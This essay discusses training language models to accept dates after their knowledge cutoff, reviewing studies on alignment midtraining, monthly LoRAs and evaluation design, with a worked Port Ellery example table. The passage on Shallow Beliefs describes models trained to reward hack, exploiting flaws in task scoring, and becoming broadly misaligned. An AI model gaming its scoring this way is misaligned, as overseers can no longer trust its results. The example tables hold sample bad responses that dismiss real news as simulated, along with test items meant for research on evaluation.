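Training on documents about AI can change how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents during midtraining and measured how often the model chose misaligned actions. It compared three kinds of text: accounts of AI systems in high-stakes situations, general fiction about well-behaved AI, and stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special token. In the last case, it then prompted the model to act as that being. Misalignment usually reached its final level fairly early in midtraining, and documents added later in midtraining changed the base model more than earlier ones did.

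*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used the same general technique to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals. It cites an earlier finding that such documents work somewhat less well near the end of training than when spread throughout pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* seems to conflict with this because it found an advantage for late documents, but it measured that advantage in the base model. Late documents might have a larger effect at first but lose more of it during later training. A developer who wants a model to expect a deployment gap should therefore measure the effect in the finished assistant.

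*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines whether the effect lasts and describes the existing evidence as mixed. In one study it reviews, documents about a constitution improved a model's behaviour in situations outside its training, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. In another, the results depended on the training settings and on cues in the context. Models can also learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations, so the training documents should say "people often use a model a year after its data ends" instead of "a late date is not a sign of a test".

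A more serious problem is that a model may learn to repeat a belief without acting on it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in other areas too. They first trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reward hack, hoping it would do so without the wider bad behaviour.

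The model described reward hacking favourably, as the documents were designed to make it do, but still became broadly misaligned. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add new associations predictably, but that it is hard to override existing ones with them.

For dates, this suggests adding the documents before fine-tuning. The base model of Gemini 3 Flash had no fixed habit of rejecting 2026, since fine-tuning it on Olmo's responses did not produce one. Documents added before fine-tuning would therefore mostly teach a new association, while in a finished Gemini model they would have to override an existing one. The finished model could learn to explain the deployment gap correctly and still call current news a simulation.

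Any fine-tuning responses in which the model doubts the date would work against even early documents. A developer should replace those responses as well, because deleting them may not remove the model's habit of doubting.

This evidence is indirect, because most of these experiments concern values or misconduct, while the deployment gap is a fact about the model's situation. A true fact that fits the rest of the training data may be easier to teach than a new attitude to reward hacking, but only an experiment on dates can show whether the model would use it.

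### A new set of weights every month

The commenter also suggested training several versions as LoRAs, each for a different period, and applying a new one every month. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix *W*, it learns two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*. Apart from a scaling factor, the model then uses

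*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 128, which the experiment on compassion for animals used, *B* and *A* together contain about one million. An operator can store a separate LoRA for each month and switch between them without retraining the whole model.

The suggestion doesn't specify what each LoRA would teach. If November's version only teaches the model that it is November, a date line in the prompt could do the same with less effort. If it also teaches October's news, it moves the model's knowledge cutoff later. In either case, the model might learn to accept dates up to November and still reject dates in December.

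In the closest published comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned on shifted years, which changed the year a model states but mostly not its verb tense. They also cite earlier attempts to refresh models by fine-tuning them on dated text or on text in chronological order. But they did not test whether a model tuned to 2029 would believe the date on a document from 2031. Without such a test, there is no reason to assume that changing the year a model treats as the present also teaches it that time will keep passing.

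Replacing the model every month would limit the harm, since it would never be more than a month or so behind. But downloaded copies would miss the updates, and customers who depend on a fixed version would have to retest their products every month. If an operator forgot to switch, the model could start rejecting the date again.

A fixed date can also be wrong from the start. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and did not reliably state later facts. The model attributed the date to its system prompt. Another user got it to provide news from as late as June 2025 without web search. If these reports are right, the wrong cutoff kept the model from stating facts it had learned. Fixing the same mistake in a LoRA would require retraining it, which is harder than editing a line in a prompt.

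Training a separate model for each period doesn't solve the problem either. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, to test financial forecasts with models that could not have learned the outcome in training. Each model took about 2,000 hours of A100 processing. To keep later information out, the team also built about 60,000 fine-tuning examples for each year from that year's documents.

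These models have unusually clean cutoffs, but nothing in this procedure teaches them to expect later events. Yan and colleagues asked the 2024 model about Claude Code, a product released after its data ends, and it made up an answer. Small models often make things up, so the strict cutoff may not be the cause. Still, a developer who wants a model to handle later events needs fine-tuning examples that include dates and events from after the cutoff.

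Such examples could cover gaps from one month to several years. No single "current year" would fit them all, so the model would have to learn to take the date from its context. OLMo2-1B learned to state the year given in its context, even though the system prompt used in its training always gave 2023.

That training also made the model worse at choosing verb tenses that fit the year in the prompt. It did worse than the model fine-tuned without a date line in all eight target years for which Van Adrichem and colleagues report detailed results. For 2029, its associative cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the other model. Training with varied dates might avoid this, but the experiment used only one date.

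### One question under four conditions

The example below doesn't come from any developer's training data. Suppose a model's training data ends on 31 January 2026 and includes information about Port Ellery, an invented harbour. The harbour closes in January 2027, and the following week a user asks, "Why did Port Ellery close last week?"

| What the context contains | Good response | Bad response |
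|---|---|---|
| No date | "I have no record of Port Ellery closing, but my information ends in January 2026 and it's probably some months later now. The port authority's website should give the reason." | "Port Ellery has not closed. You may have seen a false report on social media." |
| The date 31 January 2027 | "That was about a year after my information ends, so I can't confirm the closure or tell you the cause. The port authority's website should have a notice." | "January 2027 is still in the future, so I'll treat this as a hypothetical. A port might close because of a storm or a strike." |
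| The same date, with a notice from the port authority and a newspaper report | "The port authority closed Port Ellery on 24 January after a cargo ship damaged a lock gate. The local newspaper gives the same cause." | "In this scenario, Port Ellery closed after a ship damaged a lock gate. The reports appear to be simulated." |
| The date 31 January 2926 | "The date I was given, 31 January 2926, is probably a mistake. I have no record of the closure, but it may have happened after my information ends in January 2026." | "Port Ellery closed in January 2926 because rising seas had flooded the docks." |

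When the context gives only the date, the model should accept the date without accepting the closure, since a date and a news report need different evidence. Once the search results arrive, the model has good evidence for both and should simply answer the question.

The reasoning trace needs the same care as the answer. With the search results, a suitable trace would be "Both reports are from last week, which is after my data ends, and they agree on the cause." If the trace contained three paragraphs about whether someone had planted the notice, the example would teach the model to be suspicious even if the final answer were perfect.

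The absurd date, 2926, keeps the model from learning to accept whatever number appears in the date line. But a model might notice that the date is impossible and then treat the closure as false too, so the good response rejects only the date.

A developer would need many such sets, with different subjects, gaps and sources. Some of the reported events should be false, because if they were all real, the model could learn to believe every unfamiliar event. In one variant, the search might find a port authority notice saying that ships had sailed normally all week, and the good response would tell the user that the port seems to have stayed open. The developer could also use each pair of good and bad responses for preference optimization.

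### Designing a fair test

A model trained on the Port Ellery examples should also handle a different event on a different date. The test therefore needs dates and events that appear nowhere in the model's training data, including the synthetic documents. It should also include longer gaps, such as 24 and 36 months if the training examples go up to 18 months after the cutoff. A sudden rise in disbelief after 18 months would suggest that training had only moved the point at which disbelief begins.

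For a new model, real news from that far ahead doesn't exist yet. A developer could write fictional articles, but the model might have good reason to doubt them. Yan and colleagues' models offer a way around this, since their 2013 model can be tested on more than a decade of real later news. It has only 1.3 billion weights, though, so it might fail because it can't follow the articles. Testing it on similar articles from before its cutoff would show how much of the failure comes from the late date.

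The test also needs false dates and invented news. Otherwise a model that believes everything would get a perfect score.

| Test item | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A plausible date after the cutoff | Accept it |
| An absurd date, or one that reliable sources contradict | Question it |
| True later news with good sources | Accept it |
| Invented later news that good sources contradict | Reject it and explain why |
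| Later news, true or invented, with no source | Neither confirm nor deny it |
| Comparable news from before the cutoff | Treat it the same way when the evidence is equally good |
| A question that doesn't depend on the date | Answer without mentioning the cutoff |

Suppose one model accepts 95% of the well-sourced true reports and 90% of the invented ones that good sources contradict. Another accepts 85% of the true reports and 15% of the invented ones. The first model would score higher on true reports alone, although it barely distinguishes them from invented ones. The difference between the two rates is 5 percentage points for the first model and 70 for the second. A tester should still report both rates, because a model could have a fairly large difference and still reject a lot of true news.

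Comparing these rates would make no sense for news without a source, because the model cannot tell a true report from an equally plausible invention and should respond to both the same way.

The scoring should cover reasoning traces as well as answers, with a separate count of correct answers where the model calls the evidence fake in its trace. The model's developer is best placed to do this because it can read the full trace. Asking the model whether people use it after its cutoff would be a poor substitute, because the model in Jose and Stastny's experiment had also learned to describe its new belief correctly.

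A developer could check whether the synthetic documents themselves help by training four versions of the same model: one with the documents, one with the example responses, one with both and one with neither. Any version missing one or both kinds of material should get the same amount of unrelated text instead, so that extra training alone can't explain a difference. The developer should test the models after the last stage of training, because reinforcement learning could weaken the effect.

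The tester also has to control the date the model receives. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum user describes telling four OpenAI models to act as if it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February and reported high confidence. The user blamed a date that OpenAI had added to the prompt. In a test of date disbelief, GPT-5 mini's answer could look like a refusal to accept the tester's date, when the model had received two dates and followed OpenAI's.
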